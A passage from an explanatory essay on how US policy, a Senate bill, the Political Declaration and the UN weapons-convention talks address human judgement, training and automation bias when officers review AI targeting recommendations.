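Few official texts go into this much detail, and some do not apply to the officer's software. The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems expressly excludes all other systems. For the weapons it covers, the Department of Defense requires controls that trained operators can readily understand. The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgement. They must also monitor for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing, which would seem to include a ceasefire.

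The directive lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure but does not mention automation bias. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgement is or who decides. A former official whose office rewrote the directive points out in War on the Rocks that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and argues that describing a human as "in the loop" falsely implies continuous supervision. Yet in June 2026 a defence official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

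President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 also ordered an annual review of the directive. The 90-day deadline for the first update passed on 3 September, and on 23 September Wood and Hamilton still described the 2023 review process as current. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new rules should treat kill-chain software as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring decision-support systems under those rules.

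The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to AI throughout the national security agencies, including decision support. It keeps commanders accountable for lawful use and orders a training curriculum that covers the limitations of AI, but it does not address automation bias or how a person should review a target.

A defence bill in the Senate would go further by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though NOTUS notes that the bill does not describe that judgement. The committee's draft would also require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" such judgement, Arms Control Today reports. This is stricter than the directive, which requires weapons to be designed to allow such judgement. A weapon can meet that design requirement even if an officer approves everything after four seconds,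 but the officer arguably isn't exercising the judgement the draft requires.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is the text that deals most directly with over-reliance, but it has no legal force. More than 50 states have endorsed this US initiative, which covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. They agree that people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Each state decides what that training contains, and the experiments suggest that the content matters a great deal.

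### The UN text and the November conference

A group of government experts at the United Nations has spent several years drafting elements of an agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapon systems (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). States have not agreed on a definition of these systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the usual definitions would exclude software that only makes recommendations to an officer.

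The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (December 2025 draft) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" throughout a weapon's life, realistic simulations, and training for operators and the chain of command. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, doubted that simulations could predict the behaviour of more complex systems. Reaching Critical Will reported that some participants wanted the text to require new training whenever an AI system changes. Such training would help an officer whose software was updated on the first day of a ceasefire.

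The ICRC supported the July 2026 draft, which set out specific measures for human judgement and control and required systems to be predictable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". In September the group adopted its final report, which *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes as heavily watered down. The report still refers to human judgement and control, but Türkiye stated, according to a United Nations transcript, that these references create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

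More than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. At the convention's review conference in November, nearly 100 countries supported talks on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

Løvold, who favours binding rules, describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements, and then simply an instrument. In the draft at about 2 a.m., states would still negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by 3.30 that phrase had been removed and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". The 128 participating states agreed to draft an instrument by consensus over the next two years, without settling whether it will be binding.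 JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

### Binding rules or national policy

Supporters of a treaty want limits that a government cannot rewrite on its own. The American case gives them some support, since a single presidential memorandum put the directive up for revision and rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security. A treaty could also give other states grounds to ask how an army reviews its targets.

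Those who prefer national policy reply that the technology changes too fast. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a new policy may be out of date within six months. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official and co-wrote the paper on the aircraft experiments, said he was not especially worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write the human role in decisions on force into law. But an army's interest in reliability protects the farmer with the pipe only if the army counts shooting him as a failure, and it may never learn of the mistake.

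National policy is better suited than a treaty to settling details. An army can change within weeks the order in which a screen shows information, and the experiments suggest that such details affect what reviewers do. But outsiders rarely learn whether the army tested the change. Either a treaty or a directive could require armies to test reviewers with wrong recommendations and report how many they caught, but none of the texts above appears to do so.

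Both sides have also concentrated on autonomous weapons. If strict rules apply only to weapons that fire without approval, an army can avoid the rules by adding an officer who approves everything.
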